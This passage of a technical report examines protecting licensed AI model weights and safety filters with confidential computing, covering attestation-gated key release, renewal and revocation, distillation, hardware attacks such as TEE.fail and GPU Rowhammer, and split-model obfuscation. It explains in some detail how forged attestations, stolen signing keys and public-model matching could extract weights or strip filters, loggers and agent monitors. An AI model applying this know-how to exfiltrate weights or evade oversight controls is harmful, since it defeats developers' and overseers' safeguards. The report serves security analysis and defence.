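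The filter is often an AI model with its own weights. If the serving program loads them from an ordinary disk, the customer could substitute a filter that approves everything, and the measurement would not change. The approved program therefore has to check the filter's weights too. The program might also have a startup option that turns the filter off. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which the same image started with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key.

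Confidential AI encountered another gap in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers (packaged programs). The attestations covered a whole machine at startup, so two containers on that machine had the same attestation even if they ran different code. Any container could have fetched another's secrets. The company had to give each workload its own identity so that the broker could tell them apart.

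The logger is harder to enforce than the filter, because the customer can leave it in place and destroy what it writes. The approved program could withhold answers until an outside server confirms it has received the log. On a disconnected machine, each entry could include a hash of the one before it, so an auditor would notice a missing entry in the middle, but the customer could still discard the whole log before the auditor arrives. Many customers run a model on their own premises because they don't want the builder to see their prompts. They might accept a log of filter alarms and total use, or one that only an independent auditor can read.

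No published deployment appears to make the weights' key depend on a safety filter in this way. Confidential AI presents its system as a way to license an expensive model without letting the customer copy it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes key release as protection for weights and private data. Siddique also writes about protecting builders' intellectual property. WCM's list of measurements could cover a filter without changing the format, so adoption depends on whether builders and customers want such terms.

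*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work, and describes a way to prove to users that a filter ran. The researchers put an open-source filter and an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Each answer came with an attestation that the user could check. In ten trials, the researchers changed a line of the filter's code, and the check failed every time. Running in the enclave made answers and filtering 25 to 38 per cent slower. If the check fails, the user can distrust the answer, but the operator still has a working model.

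*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) moves closer to enforcement. It describes a prototype for regulators who want to test AI agents, which runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. For each prompt, the prototype lists the tools and system operations that the agent may use. A monitor inside the enclave blocks any action outside the list and records its decision. The attestations add less than 1 per cent overhead. The prototype is designed to stop outsiders who plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The design excludes physical attacks, and a customer with custody of the machine would be harder to defend against.

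A broker could also require other evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside an enclave and signing the results, which would let a builder require a passed test before release. OPAQUE has also developed TRACE, a specification for evidence of what software ran and which policies it enforced. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, took on TRACE in August 2026.

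None of this improves the filter itself. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety filter, on examples from a public collection of toxic conversations. It caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false. They also note that publishing a filter lets an attacker practise against it. The builder therefore has a reason to keep the filter secret, but the customer wants to inspect the software for leaks of its own data. A reasonable compromise would be to open the code to inspection and keep the filter's weights encrypted, though a customer could still probe the filter through its answers.

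### Renewal, revocation and clocks

WCM requires the serving software to renew its authorization within a set period, because a single check at startup would let the customer run the model until the next restart. If the software fails to renew, it must stop answering and wipe its key.

The renewal period determines how quickly the builder can withdraw the model, because a customer who loses permission just after a renewal can keep using the model until the next one is due. With a one-day period, the builder can end use within 24 hours, but a broker failure that lasts longer than a day will also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. With a 30-day period, customers can keep working through most broker failures, but a dishonest customer may get up to an extra month of use.

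When the software shuts down, it must also erase the decrypted weights, including those in the GPU's memory, because a loaded model no longer needs the key. The reference code represents a lapse as a change of state in a Python program, and Siddique cautions that this does not prove a production system has erased anything.

The enclave also needs to measure elapsed time. A virtual machine ordinarily takes its time from the host, which the customer controls. If the customer runs that clock at half speed, the authorization lasts twice as long, and if they stop it, the authorization never expires. WCM leaves the choice of time source to whoever deploys the system. An outside server can sign the current time, but a machine without a network connection cannot reach it. Builders could instead authorize a fixed number of tokens, which the enclave can count in its own memory without a clock. The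 customer could not get a new allowance just by restarting the software, because it would then need a new key release from the broker.

A disconnected site also needs a place for the broker. If it is on the premises, the customer can start the model without waiting for the builder, but the broker's records will not show that the builder has revoked a permission until someone updates them, and the customer has little reason to help with that. If the broker is elsewhere, someone has to carry the challenge, the evidence and the sealed key back and forth, and again for each renewal. This might be acceptable for a machine that restarts twice a year, provided the builder accepts a long renewal period.

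Revocation also has to cover old software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which a customer keeps a copy of an approved image after the builder discovers a flaw in it and releases a corrected version. If the broker still accepts the old image's measurement, the customer can start that image, get the key and use the flaw to take the weights. After releasing a fix, the builder must therefore also make sure that the broker stops accepting the flawed version.

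For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker then has fewer chances to make unauthorized requests. This is difficult to combine with hourly renewals, so a builder has to choose between limiting the key service's exposure and being able to withdraw permission quickly.

### What OPAQUE tested

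The public evidence for WCM mostly concerns the logic of its software. Siddique ran a demonstration for his Agentic AI Foundation article using version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's development kit. The program created a manifest, signed it with a builder's key and a custodian's key, and then made two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

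The test ran the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with a synthetic attestation, a placeholder key, and no enclave or model. It shows that the reference broker rejects an unlisted measurement. It cannot show that an administrator would be unable to read the weights, and it did not include the sealed transport of the key.

OPAQUE also provides 91 conformance cases that other programmers can use to check their own versions of WCM. The cases cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passed all of them: 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The processor reports in these cases trace back to synthetic certificates instead of a manufacturer's, and the suite omits the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls the result a self-test,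 not independent certification.

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it also tested the exchange on hardware, separately from the 91 cases, using an H100 GPU and confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the development kit matched across 5,948 files, as a reproducible build should. The hardware trials are better evidence than the 91 cases that the protocol works with real chips, but a successful exchange doesn't show that the system would withstand an attack. A builder would still need to test the machine it plans to use and pay people to attack it.

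### Leaks through approved software and through answers

Software can pass attestation and still leak the weights, because attestation only confirms that it is the version both parties approved. Siddique gives the example of a program with a function for exporting the weights. Engineers might have added it for backups or to move a model between servers. The program's measurement matches the manifest, so the broker releases the key, and a customer who can call the function gets a plaintext copy of the weights. Reviewers therefore need to trace every route by which weights or keys could leave the program.

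A bug in the approved software can have the same effect, and NVIDIA states that its key-release architecture does not protect against application vulnerabilities. Jin and colleagues identify a related risk in their design, which loads an unmeasured agent after the enclave starts. If the agent can execute commands, it may be able to bypass the filter. They suggest accepting only material that cannot run as code, such as prompts. A builder that lets customers add plug-ins to its serving software should apply the same rule.

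Even flawless software has to give the customer answers, which the customer can use to train a new model by distillation. The new model may be weaker, but it runs without the enclave, the filter or the renewal requirement, and the builder's broker cannot control it.

Distillation already happens on a large scale with hosted models. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites a February 2026 case in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from a frontier model. They made more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. Spreading the requests over many accounts makes each account look less suspicious. A customer with its own copy of the model doesn't need this disguise, because the builder may not see the requests at all.

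Generating the answers takes a modest amount of computing. If they averaged 500 tokens, 16 million answers would come to 8 billion tokens, which a server producing 2,000 tokens per second could generate in about 46 days. The builder could put a rate limit in the approved image, where the customer cannot remove it without losing access to the key. A limit of 10 million tokens a day would stretch the same collection to 800 days, but many businesses would find it too low for ordinary work. Filters might also block requests that look like attempts to collect training data, but the customer is entitled to ask a great many questions, and any of the answers can be used for training. Sealing the weights is therefore much better at protecting the original file than at preventing the customer from copying the model's abilities.

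### Who can switch the model off

Customers have their own reason to dislike WCM. Its design includes what is in effect a remote off switch, because the broker can refuse to renew a permission. A bank that built its fraud detection on the model could lose access if it fell out with the builder over the price, or if the builder's government ordered the builder to stop serving foreign customers. The Pentagon raised a similar fear about Anthropic, as the first section described, although Anthropic denied having such a switch.

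In OPAQUE's scheme, the builder and the custodian agree on the terms in advance and both sign them. The broker accepts only the pinned manifest, so the builder cannot quietly add a condition or remove an approved version of the software. The customer can read the renewal period and other requirements before relying on the model. This improves on a private key service whose owner can rewrite the policy at any time.

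A signed manifest doesn't force anyone to keep the broker running, so it matters who the custodian is. A builder that runs the broker itself can stop answering requests. If the customer runs it as ordinary software, the weights are at risk. An independent custodian would avoid both problems if the two sides can find one they trust and no government can compel it to act for either of them.

The broker can also run in its own enclave, as it does in Confidential AI's system. A customer could then keep the broker on its premises without being able to read the key, and the builder could not cut off service remotely. But the builder would also lose the ability to revoke permission quickly, which it may consider essential for a model with dangerous capabilities. A defence ministry might insist on a year of guaranteed operation, while the builder might refuse to license such a model for more than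 a week at a time. WCM can record and enforce a compromise once they have negotiated one.

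## TEE.fail and physical attacks on attestation

A key broker gives the weights' key to any machine with a valid attestation, so the scheme fails if someone learns the secret used to sign attestations. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC showed how to recover such secrets from fully updated Intel servers. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its main memory. The team then signed attestations on machines with no enclave running, and the forgeries passed verification. The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU.

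### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

A processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before writing it to main memory, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. But current Intel and AMD servers use deterministic encryption. As Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, the result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. In simplified form,

*C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*A*, *P*),

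where *K* is the key, *A* the address, *P* the data and *C* the ciphertext. Suppose a program writes a yes-or-no answer to the same address once a second:

| Second | The program writes | An observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 8c1f |
| 2 | no | 41d7 |
| 3 | yes | 8c1f |
| 4 | yes | 8c1f |

The observer cannot decrypt 8c1f but can tell that the first, third and fourth answers were the same. If the observer learns that the third answer was "yes", they can read the other answers and every later one at that address. A "yes" at a different address produces a different ciphertext, so the observer has to learn an answer there as well.

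Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes it as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. Model weights are a poor target because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks, which hold eight weights at two bytes each, and the same eight weights will rarely recur. A program that uses a cryptographic key is a better target because it may repeatedly fetch values from a small table.

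Intel knew of this limitation when it chose the method. Its older enclaves for personal computers mixed in a value that changed with every write, so a repeated "yes" looked different each time. They also kept a tree of counters in memory to detect altered or outdated data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that reading the tree slowed programs and storing it took memory. Intel dropped the tree for servers. The paper states that the new encryption resists only hardware attacks in which "the adversary can only see the cipher text once".

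### Recovering Intel's signing keys

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server's memory slots and control of its operating system. A device attached to the slots records encrypted traffic, while the attacker uses the operating system to steer the relevant data past it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time required at about three minutes. A remote thief would struggle to get physical access, but a customer who owns the server has both that access and control of the operating system.

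The attack's low cost makes it available to many more people. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already used a device at the memory slot to learn which addresses an enclave accessed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite a cost of around $170,000 for that equipment. They built their own from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy, and were the first to make such an attack work on DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

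The main target of TEE.fail was the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies as belonging to a genuine processor. This key certifies the attestation keys that sign the machine's attestation reports. Both TDX and SGX (Intel's enclave technology for single programs) rely on it, so an attacker who steals one key can forge reports for either.

The key leaks while it is signing. To sign a message with hash *h*, the software picks a secret one-time number *k*, computes a public number *r* from it, and then computes

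*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*,

where *d* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Anyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*. These don't reveal *d* on their own, but someone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*.

To compute *r*, the software processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up each piece in a table in memory. Each table entry has a different ciphertext, so an observer can match each lookup to an entry and learn those bits of *k*. If the pieces were four bits long, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit *k*. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

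The Intel machines the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", Intel's fully trusted rating, so a verifier that requires the latest updates would still have accepted them. With the stolen key, the researchers certified their own attestation keys and signed reports containing any measurement they chose. They could do this on any computer, even one without a TEE.

TEE.fail tested forged attestations against deployed systems. One was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect the assembly of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users undetected.

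The results on AMD were more limited. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine on the company's recent Zen 5 server processors. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its running time does not depend on the secret, but its memory traffic still revealed the keys. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't protect against a device on the memory bus. The researchers did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

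### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

NVIDIA's attestation failed for a different reason. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a GPU's report proves that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it is running in confidential mode. The evidence that Chuang and colleagues used did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine.

This is not a problem if the processor's attestation is genuine. The approved software in the virtual machine checks the GPU and sets up an encrypted session with it, so a verifier who trusts that software can also trust its choice of GPU. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads, therefore calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor". If the processor's report is forged, the approved software may not be running, and the GPU report may come from anywhere.

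Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They demonstrated this on an application that hosted programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The operator could have read users' prompts to the language model, even though the attestation gave users good reason to believe otherwise.

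### What a key broker would do with the forgery

The TEE.fail researchers did not test the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which appeared almost a year later, but its checks are similar to those they defeated. Suppose the bank from the previous section wants a plaintext copy of its licensed model and has recovered the provisioning certification key from its own server.

The bank asks the broker for a challenge and generates a pair of transport keys on an ordinary computer. It copies the approved measurement from the manifest into a report, along with the challenge and its public transport key. It signs the report with an attestation key that it has certified itself. If the broker also wants evidence from a GPU, the bank can obtain a genuine report from any suitable GPU it has access to.

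The broker finds a valid certificate chain, an approved measurement and a fresh challenge. WCM requires the processor and GPU evidence to belong to the same launch, but this does not help if the bank can forge the processor evidence. The broker encrypts the weights' key with the bank's public transport key. Because the matching private key is on an ordinary computer this time, the bank can decrypt the file and keep the weights.

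All the deployer controls tied to the key then stop working. The bank can run the model without the filter or the logger, and without renewing its authorization. Revoking the processor's certificate would prevent another release to that chip, but it wouldn't affect the copy. Giving each customer a different encryption key wouldn't help either, because every encrypted file contains the same model.

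The attack could also help an outsider who has stolen only the encrypted file. If the broker accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, the thief can buy a server, recover its key and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights over the internet, without touching the developer's or the bank's machines. A broker that accepts only listed processors would stop this, because Intel's certificate ties the recovered key to the chip it came from. It would not stop an attack on the bank's own processor, which would be on the list.

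Protecting Intel's signing keys would not be enough to fix the problem, because an attacker can also extract secrets directly from an enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants all keep the same master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted one participant's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without using a forged attestation. A broker running in an enclave on a customer's premises is in a similar position, since it holds a valuable secret on a machine that the customer can open.

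### WireTap, Battering RAM and a software attack on AMD

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, had appeared shortly before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively observes encrypted traffic, as TEE.fail does. It recovered an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the machine was in "fully trusted status". TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 and TDX.

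Battering RAM, developed by a team at KU Leuven in Belgium, interferes with memory instead of only reading it. The device, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay an older version of it. The attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said their own attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity.

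Intel and AMD had already released fixes for BadRAM, a related 2024 attack from KU Leuven. One common defence is to check at startup that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Battering RAM's device evades this one-time check because it starts redirecting memory accesses only afterwards.

These attacks all require someone to open the server, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes one that uses only software. It extracts the secret seed from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers first ran their own code on the processor's built-in security chip, then exploited weak access controls on the component that stores the seed. A locked server room does not prevent this attack, and a dishonest cloud operator could try it remotely. A broker that still accepts Milan processors should treat their attestations with suspicion.

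### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Plaintext weights in GPU memory are also exposed to Rowhammer attacks, which need no device. A program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped up to eight bits across four sections of its memory, enough to ruin the accuracy of AI models but not to steal them.

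*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) stole weights by using flipped bits to alter the GPU's page tables, which determine the parts of memory each program can access. An attacker with only permission to run programs on the GPU could then read and change everything in the A6000's memory, including the weights of another user's language model, and go on to take full control of the host computer.

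The GPUBreach experiments had error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair small errors, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence against Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and colleagues showed in *GPUThor* (September 2026) that it was not enough. With ECC off, they caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with GPUHammer's 16. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but some blocks had two or three. With ECC on, the researchers still took control of the host after four days of preparation, in an attack that took less than two minutes.

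All of these successful attacks targeted GDDR6 memory on workstation GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the GPUs tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The H100 and B200 use HBM, so the research does not demonstrate a way to steal weights from them. However, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that some Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be susceptible to Rowhammer, and the GPUBreach paper lists the attack's effect under confidential computing as "Unknown".

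The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. In a confidential deployment, the approved software should have the GPU to itself, and a customer who can only send prompts could not run such a program. A developer that lets customers run their own GPU code beside the model gives up that protection. For a customer who owns an H100 server, attacks on the main processor's memory are better demonstrated than this attack on the GPU.

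### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD both consider attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel's notice states that the research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations for the same reason.

The chipmakers exclude active tampering with a running machine, but not all physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that memory encryption does protect against passive attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. Intel designed its encryption for this case, in which an attacker sees the module's contents only once.

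This is a reasonable position for a large public cloud. The cloud company controls access to its buildings, and a customer worried about a corrupt administrator still gains a lot from an enclave that resists software attacks. The company would also lose much of its business if customers discovered it had fitted devices to their servers. Rezabek and colleagues rely on this incentive in their proposal and treat the data centre's physical security as part of what users must trust.

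But this argument does not work when the customer owns the machine, because the person guarding the server is then the person the developer wants to keep away from the weights. The 2019 memory-bus study had already noted that users might attack enclaves on their own computers to get at licences and other proprietary data. A licensed AI model is a much more valuable example of such data.

An on-premises model is therefore protected against anyone who steals the disks and against the customer's administrators if they use only software, but not reliably against the customer as an organisation. A company might not attempt a physical attack if it would lose its licence and face a lawsuit. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the model in its own building has less to fear from a court and could easily afford the equipment.

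### Guarded sites and location checks

The simplest remedy is to keep the server where the attacker can't reach it. A developer could require customers to use a dedicated server in an independent data centre, where the operator controls access to the hardware. This would suit some banks, but not a defence ministry that insists on keeping the machine in its own building. In that case, the developer could ask for tamper-evident seals, cameras and regular inspections. These might discourage tampering or reveal it later, but they can't recover weights that have already been stolen.

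If the broker is to enforce a rule about location, it needs evidence of where the server is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out, before TEE.fail, that attestation does not provide this. Several schemes try to add it, most of them by having someone vouch for a particular processor:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
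| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only AMD, and AMD intends it for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of it | Adds another component that an attacker could target |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Registration is expensive and needs a majority vote |
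| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that the verifier trusts | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

With TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. The verifier first checks the normal attestation, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. If an attacker recovers a key from a server at home and forges a report claiming to come from a well-guarded data centre, the report will carry the identifier of the home server's processor. The check fails because the data centre never certified that processor. Sakurai, who works for the company that developed the scheme, measured about five extra milliseconds per check on Intel processors.

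Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes Intel's endorsements as aimed specifically at physical attacks. So although Intel excludes these attacks from its security guarantee, it has begun helping users avoid machines where they are likely.

These checks would protect a model well in a reputable cloud. They would also stop the thief who bought a server, because the broker would not recognise its processor. They would do very little against a customer who owns the machine, since the bank could truthfully endorse a server as its own and then attack it. Sakurai's threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the certified machines, and the proposal by Rezabek and colleagues relies on the data-centre operator being trustworthy. A developer could sign the certificates itself after inspecting the site, but it would then have to trust the customer until the next inspection.

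### Changing the memory encryption

A more lasting remedy would be to make the same data look different each time the processor writes it. In the earlier notation, the encryption would include a counter *v* that increases with every write:

*C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*A*, *v*, *P*).

Someone watching the yes-or-no program would then see four unrelated ciphertexts and could not build a dictionary. The processor would also have to protect the counters, or an attacker might restore old data together with its old counter.

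A counter tree is hard to scale to the amount of memory in server enclaves. Chuang and colleagues write that server enclaves raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, roughly a 2,000-fold increase. In Intel's old design, each extra level of the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight, so an increase of that size would take four more levels. Reading one piece of data could then require several additional reads to check its counters. This would slow large AI workloads considerably, although keeping frequently used counters on the chip would reduce the slowdown.

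Integrity protection adds less overhead, but an authentication tag stored with the data can catch only an attacker who corrupts memory, not one who just reads it, as TEE.fail does. A simple tag also fails to catch a replay, because the old data comes with its old tag. Intel (2026) describes a version of its memory encryption with integrity protection, but this does not necessarily prevent TEE.fail.

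*SecDDR* (2022) proposes putting some of the protection into the memory modules. At startup, each module would prove its identity to the processor, and the two would agree on a secret key to authenticate the traffic between them. A device placed between them would not have the key, so it could not redirect data unnoticed. The scheme would require new memory modules and new processors, and authentication by itself does not hide repeated ciphertexts.

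Owners cannot install any of these changes on existing servers. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory encryption by updating the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level software. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

Programmers can meanwhile make their own software harder to attack. WireTap suggests including enough randomness in each encrypted block that the same ciphertext doesn't recur. A developer could do this for the code that handles the weights' key, but not for Intel's signing enclave, so a customer might still forge an attestation and use it to get the key.

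### Binding the GPU to the processor

A GPU report would be harder to borrow if it identified the virtual machine using the GPU. For example, the GPU could include a hash of its encrypted session with the virtual machine, and the broker could check that the processor's report contained the same one. A report from a GPU serving a different virtual machine would not match. Intel's TDX Connect, which extends the protection of TDX to attached devices, could support this kind of connection.

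That would have stopped the researchers from reusing another computer's report, but it would not stop a customer with a real confidential GPU and a stolen Intel key. The customer could write a fake virtual machine, connect it to the GPU and obtain a GPU report that matched the session, then complete the evidence with a forged processor report. In NVIDIA's arrangement the broker sends the weights' key to the virtual machine, so the customer would have the weights before the GPU received anything.

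Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposed an arrangement in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. This would give better protection, because a customer could not obtain the weights with a forged Intel or AMD report alone. The customer would have to break the GPU's security or read the memory inside its package, which is much harder than fitting a device to a memory slot.

The developer would still need the processor's enclave for other purposes. If the output filter runs on the main processor, a customer with a forged attestation could remove it and keep using the model, even if they could not copy the weights. To prevent that, the GPU would have to run the filter or withhold any answer the filter had not approved.

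## Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU

The schemes described so far rely on server GPUs with their own TEE. Most phones, personal computers and older servers have at best a processor with an enclave and an ordinary GPU, whose memory the owner can read. Developers still want to put proprietary models on such machines. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model that runs locally keeps the user's data on the device, responds quickly and works offline. GPUs with a TEE are also expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an H100, which has one, at about $30,000, more than 15 times that of a GeForce RTX 4090, which does not.

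Running the whole model in the processor's enclave would hide all the weights, but it could make the model up to 50 times slower, and the model may not fit. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives typical memory sizes of 16 to 64 megabytes for TrustZone, the enclave technology in Arm processors, and 128 megabytes for Intel's older enclaves. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, a single table of weights in one layer takes up 112 megabytes. Newer server enclaves hold many gigabytes, but their processors still multiply matrices much more slowly than a GPU.

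Designers therefore have the GPU do the matrix multiplications, which account for most of the computing, and the enclave do the rest. If the split works, the owner can run the model only with the enclave's help, so the developer could also put a usage limit in the enclave's software. The designs assume that the owner controls everything outside the enclave but cannot break the enclave itself, so they don't protect against physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

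Some designs keep selected weights in the enclave. Others give the GPU disguised weights, and the enclave removes the effect of the disguise from the results. A few combine the two methods.

| Design | What the enclave keeps | What the GPU's owner can read |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layers | All the earlier layers |
| NNSplitter | The true values of about 0.002% of the weights | The model with false values in their place |
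| TEESlice | Small private parts trained on the developer's data | A public model |
| Soter | Some layers, and secret multipliers for the others | The other layers, multiplied |
| ShadowNet | The steps between matrix multiplications, and the key to the disguise | Reordered and rescaled weights |
| TransLinkGuard | The secret order of the weights | Reordered weights |
| TSQP | Secret scaling factors | Rescaled weights |
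| ArrowCloak | The secret order, scales and mask | Reordered, rescaled and masked weights |

### A shuffled layer

TransLinkGuard is a permutation lock, meaning that it shuffles the weights and keeps their order secret. Suppose a layer receives the numbers (1, 2) and has these weights:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Second input | 4 | 0 | 6 |

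Column A gives 1×3 + 2×4 = 11, column B gives 5 and column C gives 13, so the correct output is (11, 5, 13).

Before delivery, the developer rearranges the columns as C, A, B and stores that order in the enclave. The GPU multiplies the same input by the shuffled columns and gets (13, 11, 5). The enclave then moves the three numbers back to their proper places. If *X* is the input, *W* the weights and Π the shuffle, the calculation is

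(*XW*Π)Π<sup>−1</sup> = *XW*.

The GPU's owner sees all six weights, the input and the shuffled output, but doesn't know which output belongs in which place. If the owner passes the outputs to the next layer in the wrong order, the model produces nonsense. Three columns have only six possible orders, so the owner could try them all. For 4,096 columns, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits.

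A designer can also multiply each column by a secret number, which the enclave later divides out. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better, but the enclave would have to subtract *XR* from the result, where *R* is the table of random numbers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so using the GPU would save the enclave no work. Practical designs need a disguise that the enclave can remove with little computation, and such a disguise leaves patterns for an attacker to find.

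### What a public model gives away

Many proprietary models began as public ones that a company fine-tuned on its own data. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, so an attacker can use the public model as a guide to the private one. Suppose the public version of the example layer has the columns (3.1, 3.9), (4.9, 0.2) and (1.1, 6.2). An attacker who sees the shuffled columns (1, 6), (3, 4) and (5, 0) can easily match each one to its public counterpart.

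Scaling doesn't prevent this. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) makes the column longer but doesn't change its direction. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two columns that point the same way, is 1.00 between (6, 8) and the public column A, 0.63 for B and 0.89 for C.

In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured how much public models help attackers. They reviewed 15 papers on splitting models and chose one design to represent each of five approaches. DarkneTZ protected the last layer, Serdab protected the first four layers, and Magnitude protected the largest 1 per cent of the weights. Soter protected a random fifth of the layers and multiplied the rest by a secret number. ShadowNet used the enclave for the simple steps between the large multiplications and disguised the weights outside it.

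The attacker had the public model and could query the private model, but the number of queries was limited to less than 1 per cent of its number of training examples. The enclave returned only an answer, without a confidence score. The attacker built a first copy from the exposed weights and the public model, then trained it on the answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared these copies with ones made when the enclave hid the whole model. Copies made against the five split designs were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as that baseline, and copies made with no protection were 4.24 times as accurate. An attacker facing a split design therefore still got roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy available from an unprotected model. In a larger set of tests, Li and colleagues found that copies made against split designs were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.57 times for an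 unprotected model, so the weakest design gave almost no protection.

Putting more of the model in the enclave helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that the share needing protection varied greatly between models and datasets, so no single setting worked generally. A developer would have to test each combination of model and dataset by attacking it, and might end up with so much in the enclave that the split no longer saved much time.

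### Separating the private parts before training

Zhang and colleagues blame the usual practice of fine-tuning a public model before splitting it, because by then the private training may have affected weights throughout the model. Their design, TEESlice, splits the model before the private training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged, adds private parts called slices and trains only the slices on its private data. The slices start out large enough for the model to learn the task, and an algorithm then shrinks them as far as it can without losing too much accuracy.

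The enclave holds every slice, so the only weights on the GPU are ones that anyone can download. In the researchers' tests, attackers did no better against the split model than against one kept entirely inside the enclave, and the split model was as accurate as an unsplit one. TEESlice also had less than a tenth of the computing overhead of the earlier designs. Li and colleagues later extended it to language models with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices.

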